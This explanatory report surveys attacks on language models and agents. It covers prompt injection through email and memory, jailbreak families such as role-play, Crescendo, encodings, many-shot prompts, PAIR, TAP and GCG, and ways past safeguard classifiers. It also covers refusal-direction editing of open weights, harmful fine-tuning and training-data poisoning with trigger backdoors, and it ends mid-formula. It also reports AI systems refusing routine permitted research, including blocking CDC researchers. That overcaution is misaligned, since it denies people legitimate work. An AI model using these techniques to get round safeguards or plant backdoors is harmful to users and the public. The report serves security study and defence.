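# Threat models for attacks on language models and attacks on the agents built around them

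## What does a threat model specify, and how do a language model and an agent differ as targets?

A large language model is a program that continues text by producing likely next words, and it has been trained so that the continuation usually reads as a helpful answer. An agent is a system in which such a model chooses and carries out actions over several steps. It has tools, which are functions it can call, such as search, email or running code, and often a memory that lasts between sessions. Some attackers want a chatbot to write what its developer trained it to refuse, some want to copy or corrupt the model, and some want another person's agent to hand over that person's files.

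Security engineers start with a threat model, which is a statement of what they are protecting, from whom, and what access, knowledge and resources that attacker has. A system that withstands a customer with a free account may fail against a supplier who can alter the model before anyone installs it, so calling a system secure means little without saying who the attacker is.

### The parts of a threat model

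The asset is the thing worth protecting, such as private mail, the money in an account, the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), or a developer's rule that the model must not help anyone make a nerve agent. The attacker's goal is the particular harm to that asset. The standard taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). According to the OECD's summary, it sorts goals by the property the attacker wants to violate: availability, integrity or privacy.

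Access is where the attacker can put something into the system or take something out. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) distinguishes an outsider who can only place content where the system may read it, a user with legitimate but limited rights, and a supplier who can tamper with models or tools upstream. Knowledge ranges from black-box, where the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, through grey-box, where the attacker knows the design but not the weights, to white-box, where the attacker knows everything.

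Chu's scheme has no entry for budget, which is odd because many attacks consist of repeated attempts. OWASP's *Input threats*, guidance from a nonprofit that publishes on application security, calculates that an attack needing 10,000 queries takes about seven days against a service that allows one query a minute. It also warns that many attacks become far easier once the attacker can see the model's details, so knowledge can substitute for budget.

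The last part of a threat model is persistence, which matters more for agents than for chatbots. Chu asks how long after being planted an attack takes effect. It may take effect immediately, after a few turns of a conversation, or weeks later if the attacker's text stays in an agent's memory until a later session reads it. In that last case, no single session contains evidence of both the planting and the harm.

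### What the model reads

A language model takes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers. It uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Once training has fixed the weights, this process takes in only the token sequence and produces only more tokens.

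An application's developer therefore has to put everything into that one sequence. In *SoK*, a study of how attackers construct injected text, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) write the sequence as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), u is the user's message, and d is a set of data segments (documents, web pages, tool outputs, stored memories). The model should follow s and u and treat d only as material to work on. Special markers show where each part begins, but the markers are also tokens, and the model treats them as boundaries only because it was trained to. Respan (2026), a vendor summarizing OWASP's current list of risks, describes the parts as arriving in one stream with no enforced trust boundary between them.

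For a plain chatbot, s and u may be all there is. An agent rebuilds the sequence at every step, and the code that does so is its orchestration, which some writers call the harness. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, reduce that code to two functions, φ and ψ, with the model M between them:

- context = φ(task and history so far, memory, installed skills)
- output = a sample from M, given that context
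- action = ψ(output, history, memory, skills)

The first function determines the model's input. The second turns the model's text into an operation, which it may check, block or ask the user to confirm. Carrying out the operation produces an observation, such as the text of a web page, which is added to the history, and the loop repeats. Anything an attacker puts into one observation can therefore remain in the model's input for every later step of the task.

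### An email assistant and its trust boundaries

For example, an assistant might read its owner's mail, search their files, send replies and keep notes between sessions. The owner asks it to answer this week's supplier queries. The orchestration code combines the system prompt, the request and some old notes into the model's context and runs the model, which calls the mail-reading tool. The code fetches the messages and adds them to the context. The model then calls the file-search tool, gets back two contracts, drafts and sends a reply, and writes a note that this supplier prefers to hear from the accounts department.

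The table lists each component and who can write to it. The last column gives the authority that AI vendors intend each channel to have, using the tiers that Damianakis and Psounis compiled from several vendors' documents. They caution that the tiers are not a standard.

| Component | What it contributes | Who can write to it | Intended authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The model's behaviour, with its trained-in safety rules | The developer, and anyone who can alter the training data or the model file | Absolute, for the safety rules |
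| System prompt | Standing instructions | The application's developer | High |
| Owner's request | The task | The owner, or someone logged in as the owner | Medium |
| Inbox | Text of messages | Anyone who knows the address | None |
| Files | Text of matching documents | The owner, and anyone who shares a document with the owner | None |
| Notes | What the assistant saved earlier | The assistant, and so indirectly anyone whose text it has read | None |
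| Sending tool | Replies to the outside world | The model's output, by way of the orchestration | Not a channel the model reads |

A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. The assistant has one where strangers' mail and shared files enter the context. It has another where the model's output becomes an action, because the action runs with the owner's credentials. A third lies between sessions, where notes saved earlier are loaded and look like the assistant's own knowledge. A fourth lies between the supplier of the weights and the company that runs the service, and the weights cross it before the assistant is deployed.

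Ruan and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot modify the weights or the orchestration, and they give each of four attackers one channel. The first writes the user's task. The second writes something the agent will read while doing a harmless task, in this case an email. The third has already contaminated the agent's memory. The fourth has supplied a poisoned skill or plug-in, such as a calendar add-on whose description contains hidden instructions. Their scheme excludes an attacker who plants a backdoor in the weights (behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present), because that attacker needs the kind of access the supplier has.

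Most of the table's "None" entries describe how agents should work rather than how they do. Chu observes that agent implementations mostly treat data from the environment as highly trustworthy, although it should be the least trusted source in the chain, and traces indirect prompt injection to this misplaced trust. *Toward Secure LLM Agents* (Ling, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers, models agent security as an interaction of information flow, delegated authority and persistent state. A bare model has only information flow. At worst it produces bad text, which a person still has to act on. The email assistant also has delegated authority, so it can send the contracts itself, and persistent state, so it can write a note that makes it send them again next month.

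### The route of an attack and the fault it exploits

It is easy to slide from "the attack came through the email tool" to "the email tool is broken". The route of an attack and the fault it exploits are separate matters. A direct attack goes at the model itself, through what a user types or through the weights, training data or outputs. A pipeline attack arrives through the tools, memory, retrieved content or orchestration. Whichever way it comes, the thing that gives way may be the model's behaviour or an ordinary flaw in software. All four combinations occur:

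| | The model's behaviour is at fault | Ordinary software is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | The owner wraps a request for a fraudulent letter in role-play, and the model writes what it would otherwise refuse | A customer sends the costliest requests possible, and the service has no spending limit |
| Pipeline attack | A stranger's email contains an instruction to forward the owner's contracts, and the model obeys | A malformed attachment makes the file reader run the sender's code, though the model never sees a word of it |

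The lower left cell is indirect prompt injection. In that attack, the mail server delivered a message, the tool fetched it, and the orchestration pasted it into the context, all as their programmers intended. The model then treated a sentence in a stranger's email as an instruction. Fixing every bug in the mail tool would not stop the attack, but substituting a model that never follows instructions in email would, even with the pipeline unchanged. The failure is therefore at the model level, in how the model responds to its input, even though that input arrived through the pipeline. The pipeline does determine how much harm follows, since an assistant with no sending tool could make the same mistake and leak nothing. For this reason, security engineers see the attack as a case of the confused deputy, an old pattern in which a program is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks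 them.

Some real attacks span more than one cell. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about this research, described one in August 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were returning their models' hidden reasoning to customers in encrypted blocks, and all the models in a family shared a key. Researchers could feed a strong model's block to a weaker model in the same family and jailbreak the weaker model into writing out the reasoning in plain text. The attack needed both a software design flaw, the shared key, and a model-level failure, the jailbreak. It stopped working after the researchers reported it.

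Later that month Willison wrote up an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent unpacked an archive and ran innocent-looking code, which loaded the attacker's file in place of a standard library module. Willison first classified this as prompt injection, then accepted a reader's correction that the model had never followed a malicious instruction. The model arguably showed poor judgement in unpacking a stranger's archive, but the hostile file ran because of how the programming language finds modules, so the case belongs mostly in the lower right cell.

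### Jailbreak or prompt injection?

Researchers disagree on what "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" cover. According to Respan's account of its 2026 list, OWASP defines prompt injection as any input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. Under this definition, a jailbreak is a direct injection that aims to break the safety rules. Li and Fung (2025), in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, likewise put the two in one category and call them closely related and often overlapping.

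Willison (2024), who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that it is not the same thing as jailbreaking. The name is an analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker's input is joined to a trusted database command. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* preserves definitions under which an attack counts as prompt injection only if it joins untrusted text to trusted text. Jailbreaking, on this view, targets the safety filters inside the model. Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, had long held that one was a subset of the other, but gave up that view after a discussion on X that included Willison.

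Other papers define the terms differently. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), a taxonomy of attacks, reserves "prompt injection" for instructions that arrive through external sources such as web content, files and tool descriptions, which eliminates direct prompt injection as a category. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) keeps direct prompt injection, distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking by the adversary's objective, and adds that the jailbreaker is typically the user.

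Damianakis and Psounis have the most convincing account, because it explains why the others cannot settle whether one term contains the other. They define a jailbreak by its goal and target, as an attack on the model's safety training to get forbidden content. They define injection by how it works, with the attacker's text overriding the instructions of an application or a user. Making a translation tool produce program code is an injection that breaks no safety rule. Persuading a model that has no system prompt to produce forbidden content is a jailbreak with no instruction to override. Many attacks are both, but neither category contains the other.

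A threat model should identify who is attacking whom. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The user sees every answer and can rephrase and retry many times. In prompt injection, a model obeys text from an untrusted source as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in content the system reads, and in that case the user is usually the victim. The attacker is a third party who may have only one email in which to succeed and may never see what the assistant did with it. The two attackers differ in their access, number of attempts and goals, even when they write much the same text.

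### Counting successes

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked goals, that succeed under a stated test. The choice of denominator can turn a small number into a large one. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) calls the original harmful request a seed prompt and its adversarial rewriting an attack prompt, and one seed may have hundreds of rewritings. Success per attempt counts each try. Success per goal counts the seed as lost once any try works. If every try independently has probability p, then K tries reach the goal with probability

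1 − (1 − p)^K.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put in a 1% chance and 392 tries, and the result is 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues took the number 392 from the work of Huang and colleagues, whose jailbreak varies the settings by which a model samples its words. Huang and colleagues had reported that it met 89% of goals on Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for an older method called GCG. But they drew 392 answers to each request for their own method and submitted the most promising one for scoring, while they drew only one answer for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues also tried using no jailbreak. They sent 160 plain requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, drew fifty answers to each at a very random sampling setting, and found at least one success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods that Junjie Chu and colleagues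 had tested with those requests scored 88% on that model, under a different judge. Some of the requests would not violate any provider's policy on any reasonable reading, which is a reason to distrust both figures.

Mistakes by the judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as a success, can also distort results. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both truly fail half the time and the judge is right on 80% of each system's answers. The measured failure rates average 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because the judge overcounts failures for the first and undercounts them for the second.

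Even a low success rate per attempt can give an attacker a good chance against something like the email assistant if they can send many messages. Damianakis and Psounis found that about 2% of the distinct submissions to two public prompt-injection contests achieved their objective. An attacker with a 2% chance on every message would have an 87% chance of getting through at least once in a hundred messages, though this is only an illustration, because real attempts vary a great deal in quality. In June 2026 Willison reported on a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and make it leak a secret. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts, an impressive result for one goal on one system. If the attempts are treated as independent, the success rate per attempt is below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. At a rate of 0.05%, an attacker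 would have a 50% chance of success after about 1,400 messages. Willison cautioned that a more sophisticated attacker might still get through.

A success rate also applies only to the kinds of attack tested. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to run 72 indirect-injection scenarios against Claude Code in auto mode, in which a classifier approves the agent's commands instead of the user. None of the 720 attempts succeeded with the three Claude models tested, according to results Willison relayed on August 8, 2026. Less than three weeks later, Rehberger's archive got past the same mode, and Rehberger estimated that it worked 80% of the time. Both figures can be right, because the archive gave the model no instruction to obey and so would not normally be part of a prompt-injection test.

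## How do attackers get a model to break its rules through its inputs?

A jailbreak requires only text, so anyone with an account can attempt one. The main obstacle is safety training, in which the developer teaches the model to refuse some requests. Many services also use a separate model to screen inputs and outputs.

### What safety training teaches

A model first learns to continue text from a vast collection of writing, some of which explains how to cause serious harm. The developer then trains it on a much smaller set of conversations, where good answers include helping with an essay and refusing to help make a nerve agent. Human raters or other models score the answers, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. This makes the model likely to refuse requests that resemble the harmful ones in the training examples, but it doesn't give the model a list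 of forbidden topics.

Models learn to refuse requests that resemble the refusal examples in their training, but resemblance is a loose criterion. A model picks up languages, ciphers and file formats from general text, and the refusal examples cover only some of them, so it may be able to decode a request in a form it has hardly any training in refusing. Refusal also competes with other behaviour that the same training rewards, such as following instructions, staying in character and being useful. A jailbreak can succeed by strengthening one of these other behaviours for a single answer, without weakening the tendency to refuse.

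Sometimes a model refuses a request and then complies with it in the same reply. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that first declined, saying the request amounted to emotional abuse, then listed the manipulation tactics anyway as things "to recognise".

A model's refusal of a plain request is therefore weak evidence that it will refuse the same request in disguise. For the nonprofit FAR.AI's report *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) sent requests about mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The model refused every plain request, but each of the three jailbreaks they then tried through DeepSeek's own API (the interface through which programs call a model) worked on at least 98% of requests in every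 domain.

The quickest jailbreak took about 15 minutes. It used a fake developer test mode that someone had shared on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged. A jailbreak built on an invented user with special authorisation took 45 minutes and needed control of the system prompt. The slowest took 150 minutes and also needed a feature that lets the customer write the beginning of the model's reply. The testers used it to insert a fake safety assessment approving the request, after which a refusal was no longer the natural continuation.

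### The families of jailbreak

In persuasion and role-play attacks, the attacker makes the request in plain language but changes the context around it. The attacker may claim to be a compliance officer who has to model a fraud, or may ask for the same material as a scene in a novel. Real compliance officers and novelists make similar requests and usually deserve an answer, so developers cannot simply train the model to refuse them all.

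In gradual escalation, the attacker spreads a prohibited request over a conversation. The first question is harmless and each later one goes slightly beyond the model's last answer, so no single message looks much like the examples the model was trained to refuse. A well-known version is Crescendo. *BioRT-Bench*, by Ahamed, Nguyen and colleagues, includes it among four attacks on the biological safeguards of recent models.

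Attackers can disguise a request by encoding it in a format such as Base64, translating it into another language, putting it in a picture of text, or presenting it as a gap in a document for the model to fill. These disguises work when the model can decode the request but its training to refuse doesn't cover requests in that form.

Another group of attacks exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input. The attacker fills a long input with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then puts the real question last. Some models accept hundreds of pages of input, which is enough room for hundreds of these exchanges.

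Attackers can also use another model to write the prompts. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), an attacking model repeatedly reads the target's refusal and rewrites the prompt. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) builds a tree of candidate prompts, scores the replies and drops the weak branches. Franco ran both with uncensored open-weight models on local hardware so that the attacking model would not itself refuse.

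Gradient-based search is the most demanding. A gradient measures how a small change in each part of the input would change the probability of a given output, and computing it requires the weights. GCG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, searches for a string of tokens that maximises

P(the answer opens by agreeing | request + string).

An attack string found using gradients often looks like gibberish. Attackers outside the developer can't compute gradients for a closed model, but they can find a string on open models and try it on the closed one. Transfer of this general kind still happens. A guest on a September 2026 podcast, CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, described jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that worked on frontier systems.

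| Family | Access the attacker needs | Knowledge the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion and role-play | One message | A plausible reason for asking |
| Gradual escalation | A conversation, with sight of each reply | Enough of the subject to choose the next question |
| Disguise and encoding | One message, or an image if the model accepts images | Which disguises the model can decode |
| Many examples | A very long input | What a compliant exchange looks like |
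| Search by another model | Many queries, and hardware or an account to run the attacking model | Only the target's replies |
| Gradient search with transfer | The weights of an open model, and queries to the closed target | Everything about the open model, nothing about the inside of the closed one |

### Getting past a second model

A safeguard classifier is a separate model that blocks requests or answers it judges harmful. Anthropic deployed its Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced layered defences with ChatGPT Agent two months later (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). Some classifiers read the user's request or the model's answer, and others read the model's intermediate reasoning or its activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

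Screens on a model's inputs and outputs force an attacker to meet conflicting demands. A cipher may get a request past a screen that cannot decode it, but the model must be able to decode it. The answer must then be useful to the attacker without being recognisable to the output screen. Asking for the answer in cipher might achieve this, but the model's intermediate reasoning may still be in plain language that a monitor can read. Timm and colleagues expect monitors of activations to be harder to fool than text filters in many cases, because a disguise can change the text without changing what the model computes about its meaning.

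If a tenth of attempts fooled the model and a tenth fooled the screen, and the two were independent, one attempt in a hundred would get past both. Real layers are not independent. A good cover story may fool both, which raises the figure towards one in ten. But a disguise heavy enough to get past the screen may also make the attack unreadable to the model, so Timm and colleagues allowed only one encoding per attack.

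Layered safeguards can also fail completely. CyberScoop reported that work with government red-teamers (testers who play the attacker) uncovered a universal jailbreak of Claude so severe that Anthropic restructured its whole safeguard architecture instead of patching the vulnerability.

Every screen also blocks some people who mean no harm. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* compares refusals on 61 routine tasks, adapted from published research, and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a biological hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many of the systems refused routine tasks about as often as hazardous ones, or more often, which is roughly what refusing at random would produce.

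That is a poor result, though the hazards were hidden on purpose, and LatchBio could not separate the effect of classifiers from that of other safeguards. Outside benchmarks, The Next Web reported that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the CDC, the US public health agency, who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak.

The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, and gives refusals more weight. It includes both because a model that refused everything would get the best score on a test that counted only refusals.

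### What testers found in 2026

FAR.AI's July leaderboard compares four companies' flagship models under the same attacks. Timm and colleagues broke down jailbreaks, most of them public, into 67 building blocks, such as cover stories, encodings and scripted follow-up questions. These blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more. The 360 test requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

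A combination had to work on half of 8 requests in a domain, then on half of 24 others, and finally on 75% of all 72. The testers called a combination that passed all three tests a universal jailbreak, because an attacker could reuse it for most requests in that domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among the expert's 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
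| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Attacks may have succeeded more often than the reported numbers suggest. On 600 responses labelled by people, the automated judges missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed ones. A more important limitation is that the tests used only static attacks, which don't change in response to the target's answers. Timm and colleagues left out PAIR-like and gradient methods as too resource-intensive to run across so many combinations, though they acknowledge that these can be especially effective against the best-defended models.

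Franco's study covers part of that gap, but only for Anthropic's models. It used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and counted an attempt as a success only when at least four of five judge models, each from a different vendor, agreed. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded. For tree search, an attempt is a whole search on one request and can involve many prompts.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
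|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Tree search, counting only attempts the model answered | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| One persuasive message | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| One persuasive message, counting only attempts the model answered | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Fixed disguises and templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

Fixed disguises alone now rarely work on these models. Fable 5's advantage under tree search comes largely from empty replies, which it returned to 44% of attempts across the two main attacks, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. For a company choosing a model, an empty reply is as safe as a refusal, but it doesn't show how the model behaves when it does answer.

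The models differ much more in their resistance to persuasion, and the newest of the three did worst. Franco attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer attacking model than the one used on Fable 5, so the size of the decline in resistance is uncertain. The decline is probably real, because a stronger attacker alone should have raised success everywhere, but success on child-safety requests under tree search fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. We would expect such mixed results if models learn refusal from examples, because more training on one kind of request helps with that kind but need not help with others.

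In the two attacks tried on all three models, the models were weak on mostly different topics. Opus 4.8 complied with 26.7% of attempts about phishing and ransomware, while both Fable models complied with none or almost none. Fable 5.1 complied with 45.6% of attempts about psychological manipulation, and Fable 5 was the worst of the three on misinformation.

FAR.AI lists no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, yet one in twenty of Franco's tree searches succeeded against it. The results differ because FAR.AI looked for a reusable prompt that would get the model to answer most requests in a dangerous domain, while Franco's searches could tailor a new prompt to each request, and many of those requests were far milder than requests about weapons. On cybersecurity, the one domain that clearly appears in both studies, tree search succeeded against Fable 5 only 0.6% of the time. The filters and monitoring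 of a production service, which Franco did not model, would lower the success rate further.

An attacker with one plan doesn't need a universal jailbreak. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that two gave information for building a mass-casualty bomb and two for attacking the electrical grid, each in under 12 hours.

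### From one attempt to a hundred

Gray Swan, a company that holds public jailbreaking contests, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. The attacks include single messages and longer conversations. In results from November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards broke 1.4% of the time on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological weapons, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon.

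An attacker can try again. For 100 independent attempts at 1.4% each, the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives

1 − (1 − 0.014)^100 ≈ 0.76.

If attempts were independent, a safeguard that blocks 98.6% of them would let through about three in four attackers who each tried 100 times. But attempts are not independent. Suppose the 1.4% success rate is an average over ten kinds of request, nine of which the model never answers and one on which each attempt has a 14% chance. An attacker who wants one of the ten, picked at random, then has about a 10% chance of success after 100 attempts. When success rates differ between requests or attackers in this way, the true figure is always lower than the one calculated by assuming independence.

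Gray Swan's contest shows how much people can differ in their success at breaking models. From November 16 to 27, 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages produced a break. If each message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, anyone who sent 100 would have had a 94% chance of at least one break. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, got one. Many of the rest may have sent just a few messages, but the successful quarter averaged more than 130 breaks each, which looks more like skill and reusable tricks than luck.

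Franco's searches show the same pattern on a smaller scale. In tree search against the two Fable models, about half of the successes came at the first of three steps, and the yield had fallen sharply by the third. The requests that have not succeeded after the early tries are mostly the harder ones.

An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better on the fiftieth try than on the first, and once a prompt works, it is almost certain to work again. After someone posted the test-mode jailbreak for DeepSeek's earlier model, anyone else could expect a jailbreak to take 15 minutes.

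Cost may be the better measure for this reason, since it can count the failed tries, the price of each and the value of a prompt that works repeatedly. Timm and colleagues estimate it roughly as

cost ≈ price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried before one works.

The simulated attacker tries each candidate jailbreak on 8 requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. It then tests the remaining candidates on 103 requests, enough to be fairly sure that a jailbreak is reliable. The number of candidates tried includes a correction for near-duplicates, because ten variants of one trick are harder to find by chance than ten different tricks.

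With this method, finding a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. In biology, it found none for either model. An attacker who skipped the quick screen would pay several times more.

FAR.AI's headline figures of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini are simpler averages, calculated by dividing the money spent by the number of jailbreaks found. The announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every domain. That overstates the result, because the technical report records no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

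For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the report gives a lower bound of $14,200 on the cost of finding a successful attack. When n candidate attacks all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, and the testers converted that limit into a dollar cost. The bound applies only to an attacker who searches at random through the same pool of static attacks. A cleverer attacker might pay less, and one limited to these methods might never succeed.

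The dollar figures also leave out the attacker's time and the work of building the toolkit. They depend on what the provider charges per query, so a price cut would make a model look easier to break even if its safeguards hadn't changed. The figures are most useful for comparing models, because the ranking of the four stayed the same under every setting the testers tried, though the amounts changed.

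The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, partly because cost does not measure how much harm a successful jailbreak enables. Ferreira (2026) describes the scale in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

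## How do attackers interfere with a model's weights, training data and outputs?

An attacker with access to a model's weights or training data can change the model itself, whereas a jailbreak leaves it unchanged, so it still refuses the same requests from other users. An attacker who can only collect the model's outputs doesn't change it either, but may be able to train a competing model with many of the same abilities using those outputs.

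### Weights that anyone can download

Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and run it on their own hardware, where no provider screens requests or keeps logs. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing how well safeguards survive such changes, cites earlier findings that fine-tuning (further training on a small new dataset) can suppress refusals with a few harmful examples. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, so a company that adapts a model to its own paperwork may do this by accident.

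Refusal is easy to remove because safety training adds it on top of knowledge that the model keeps. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) argue in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that attackers who fine-tune a model are often removing refusals rather than teaching it anything new. They build on Arditi and colleagues' finding that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Roughly, harmful requests on many subjects shift the activations in a similar way, and the shift leads to a refusal. Someone with the weights can edit them to suppress this shift without further training.

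Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive tampering. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and rewards the model for still refusing afterwards. SEAM is designed so that training the model towards harmful answers also damages its general abilities. Both assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues instead edited the refusal signal out of Llama 3.1 8B, and measured how many harmful requests it answered on three standard test sets before and after.

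| Safeguard | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

The "after" figures make the attack look more effective than it is, because a request counted as a success if any of 96 edited versions of the model answered it. When the testers picked one version in advance by trying it on other requests, SEAM's figures were 58%, 84% and 8%. TAR looks much stronger, but its HarmBench result is doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, the best of 96 versions scores 77% on that test and a single version picked in advance scores 40%, which is hard to reconcile with the 33% figure. The paper's remedy, which trains the model against this kind of edit, lowered success rates by only 10–20%.

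Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data looks more promising, because an attacker has little to uncover in a model that never learned it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered data appeared to resist more adversarial fine-tuning on biology than earlier work had tested. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different models, data and settings. Filtering also works better for some subjects than others. A developer can remove papers on pathogens, but a model trained on ordinary novels and emails will still learn a good deal about manipulating people. An attacker who has the removed papers can also train the model on them.

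### Weights behind a provider's service

Customers can sometimes change a closed model without access to its weights, because several providers sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains and runs a private version of the model. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) attacked models from OpenAI and Google this way. At the time, OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock screened for harmful fine-tuning, but Google's Vertex AI did not. Screening helps, but *TamperBench* notes that attackers can construct training data that gets past it and still produces harmful behaviour.

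An attacker who wants to make unrestricted changes to a closed model must first steal its weights. These are files on a company's servers, and a thief would try to get them like any other valuable files, through a stolen password, a bribed employee or an unpatched machine. The theft doesn't depend on how the model responds to text, and the usual defences apply, such as limiting access, encrypting files and watching for large transfers. Once the weights are stolen, the attacker has the same control as someone who has downloaded an open model, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

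An intruder with write access to the servers could replace the model that customers receive with an altered one. Signing and provenance checks are meant to guard against this.

### Poisoned training data

Poisoning means adding examples to a model's training data to change what it learns. The aim is often a backdoor, which ordinary tests are likely to miss. Developers collect much of their data from the public web, where anyone can publish. They also buy examples from contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though researchers have done less work on how practical this is.

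Older studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Souly, Rando and colleagues found that 250 such documents were enough to poison the model (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025).

Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on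 more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

If this holds for larger models, bigger datasets make the attacker's job easier, because they offer more places to plant a document while the number of documents needed stays the same. But producing gibberish is a mild form of sabotage. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it before a model had learned to follow instructions. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and earlier studies of that question are inconclusive. The largest model in the experiment was also small by current standards.

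In their fine-tuning experiments, they tested a more harmful attack, training Llama 3.1 8B to comply with dangerous requests only when a trigger followed them. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

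Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data to poisoned training data can make the poison work rather than dilute it. They told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it continue 5,000 sequences of numbers for a user with a particular name. The answers contained only numbers, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them never replied in German. When the researchers added 100,000 number sequences written for other users without the German instruction, the new model replied in German to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned the name, and to none that did not.

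Clarke and colleagues suggest that the explanation is a problem of attribution. In the poisoned examples, the name and the number task always occur together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. Training favours the task, because it is the more prominent feature, and an ordinary question contains no number task. Clean examples show the task without any hint of German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. Their simplified model gives the strength of the backdoor as

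L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

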